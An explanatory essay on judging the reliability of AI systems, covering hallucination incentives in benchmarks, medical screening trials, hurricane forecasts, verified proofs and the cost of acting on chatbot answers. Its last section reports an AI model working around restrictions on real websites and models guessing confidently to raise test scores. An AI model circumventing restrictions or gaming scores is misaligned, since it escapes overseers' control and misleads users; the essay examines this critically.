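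Measures designed for single answers may also be inadequate when a system acts by itself. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), such a system has to decide repeatedly whether to act, gather more evidence, verify a result or ask for help. A system could estimate its chance of being right quite well and still ask for help too late.

### Why models guess

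In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (written "03-07", so possibly 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give one only if the training text contained it. An obscure person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, while the capitals of countries appear often. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

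The proof builds on an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were each the only one of their species she saw. She should expect about one in five of the next birds to belong to a species she hasn't recorded. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in a collection of text indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. If someone's birthday is missing from the text, a pretrained model that has learned to complete sentences as people do will still fill in a date, and the date will almost always be wrong.

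Post-training could make the model answer "I don't know" instead, and it often does reduce such errors. But developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

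*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

When o4-mini gives an answer, it is right about 21% of the time, compared with about 43% for GPT-5-mini, yet o4-mini scores higher by the usual measure. Most people who wanted a fact would be better off with GPT-5-mini. Its lower score was not due to less knowledge. When the instructions said to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini did under the same instructions.

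Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With scoring equivalent to a loss of three or nine points for each error, all four scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. The questions were obscure, and most of these models have successors now, but the result shows that a model can be told the penalty for an error and still guess too often.

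In one simple check, the model answered each question twice and gave no final answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary version of the test, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject the check.

This account of made-up facts doesn't depend on whether models understand. Students who bluff in an exam usually understand the question, so made-up facts are poor evidence about whether a system understands. They are still a good reason to distrust its answers on obscure details.

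### Error rates on the same kind of task

For many uses, the best evidence is a record of how often the system has been wrong on similar cases, and its general reputation is a poor substitute. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 invented names of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. Individual models described between 0.5% and 92% of the invented microbes as if they were real. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the best result, slightly better than the full GPT-5. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would have got a perfect score, so a microbiologist would also need to know how often each model is right about real species.

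The evidence from breast cancer screening is much better. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, reports a trial of 105,934 women. They were randomly assigned either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them spot suspicious areas.

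| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row counts cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These later diagnoses provide a check that doesn't depend on what the software or the radiologists concluded at the screening. The difference in that row could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did so, since the results were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. An earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that the AI procedure reduced image-reading work by 44%.

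The trial measured radiologists and software working together, so it doesn't show how well the software would perform alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the same review, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. The review warns against relying on an average of the three main trials because they addressed different questions.

A system that performs well in one place also may not do so in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, where it found more cancers than the first radiologist had. The researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. They found that the new data differed enough from the old images that they had to readjust the score at which the system flags a mammogram.

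The Swedish result also provides little evidence about chatbots that offer a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points things out in images. The review treats open-ended diagnosis as a separate kind of task.

Hurricane forecasts can be checked even sooner, because the storm's path is known within days. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company has an interest in saying so, but others have also checked the model's forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National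 Hurricane Center. By early September, the model had predicted storms' paths in 2026 better than any other publicly available model, and better than the center's official forecasts.

In October, conventional models at first had Hurricane Isaias heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm could be luck, so the model's record over the season is better evidence. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) points out that DeepMind's AI competitors do not share that record.

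The radiologists and forecasters didn't have to decide whether their software understands cancer or wind. That software isn't built for conversation, but the same method works for language models wherever somebody can find out later whether the answer was right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check an answer directly instead of relying on the track record of whoever produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

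Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, which means OpenAI published results on fewer than one in ten. That would be a terrible record for a source whose answers nobody could check, but it matters much less in mathematics, where people can check the proofs and discard those that fail.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a proof checker can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error in a step that the code covers would make the check fail. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the manuscript claims to prove, but this is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line. Readers of the rest have to check the argument themselves or wait for someone else to. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for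 these manuscripts, because they reflect only the errors found within a day.

The proof checker is a good test because it works differently from the model. Asking the same model twice is a weaker test because the model can make the same mistake both times. This is presumably why many of GPT-5's wrong answers passed the consistency check on SimpleQA.

### When an answer is worth acting on

How reliable a source has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a small importer pays an adviser £10 for each question about customs duties. A right answer from a chatbot saves the £10, but acting on a wrong one costs £90 in penalties. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the average gain from acting on an answer is:

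10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.9, so a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would lose the firm money. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their proposed tests, where a penalty of nine points means that a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

Now suppose that a clerk can look up each answer in the published tariff for £1. The clerk catches 95% of the errors and never rejects a right answer. When an answer fails the check, the firm asks the adviser as before. For 1,000 questions, the firm gains or loses:

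| Chatbot is right | Acting without a check | Acting after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | £5,000 | £8,275 |
| 90% | £0 | £7,550 |
| 80% | −£10,000 | £6,100 |
| 40% | −£50,000 | £300 |

In the third row, for example, the 800 right answers save £8,000. The clerk misses 10 of the 200 errors, which costs £900, and the checks cost £1,000. Checking lowers the accuracy the firm needs to break even from 90% to about 38%, so a cheap check can be worth more than a much better chatbot.

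Good confidence estimates can help even without a check. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence correctly separates 500 answers that are 95% likely to be right from 500 that are only 65% likely. The firm can gain £2,500 by acting on only the first 500. If the chatbot gave 80% as its confidence every time, it would be just as well calibrated, but the firm shouldn't act on any of its answers.

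The result also depends on how much the check costs. If the clerk took so long that each check cost £10, the firm might as well ask the adviser. In her 2023 lecture on medicine, Bender concluded that vetting a language model's output takes so much time and expertise that the output is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting". This is plausible for a long summary of a patient's history, because the doctor would have to reread the whole record to check it. It is much less plausible for a question whose answer is in a published table, or for a proof that a computer can verify.

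### Competent systems with the wrong aim

An error rate measures how often a system gets a task wrong, but a system can be good at something nobody wanted it to do. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Working around a restriction takes skill, so greater competence alone would not prevent such actions and might make the problem worse.

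Tests that reward guessing produce a milder version of the problem. GPT-5-mini held back or guessed depending on its instructions. A model whose training has favoured high scores may answer confidently even when it has the information to identify its answer as doubtful, and teaching it more facts would not remove the incentive.

A record of right answers is enough for a system that only gives answers that people then check. Someone who lets a system send messages, change files or spend money also needs to limit its access and log its actions, because a correct final result doesn't show that the system stayed within its permissions.
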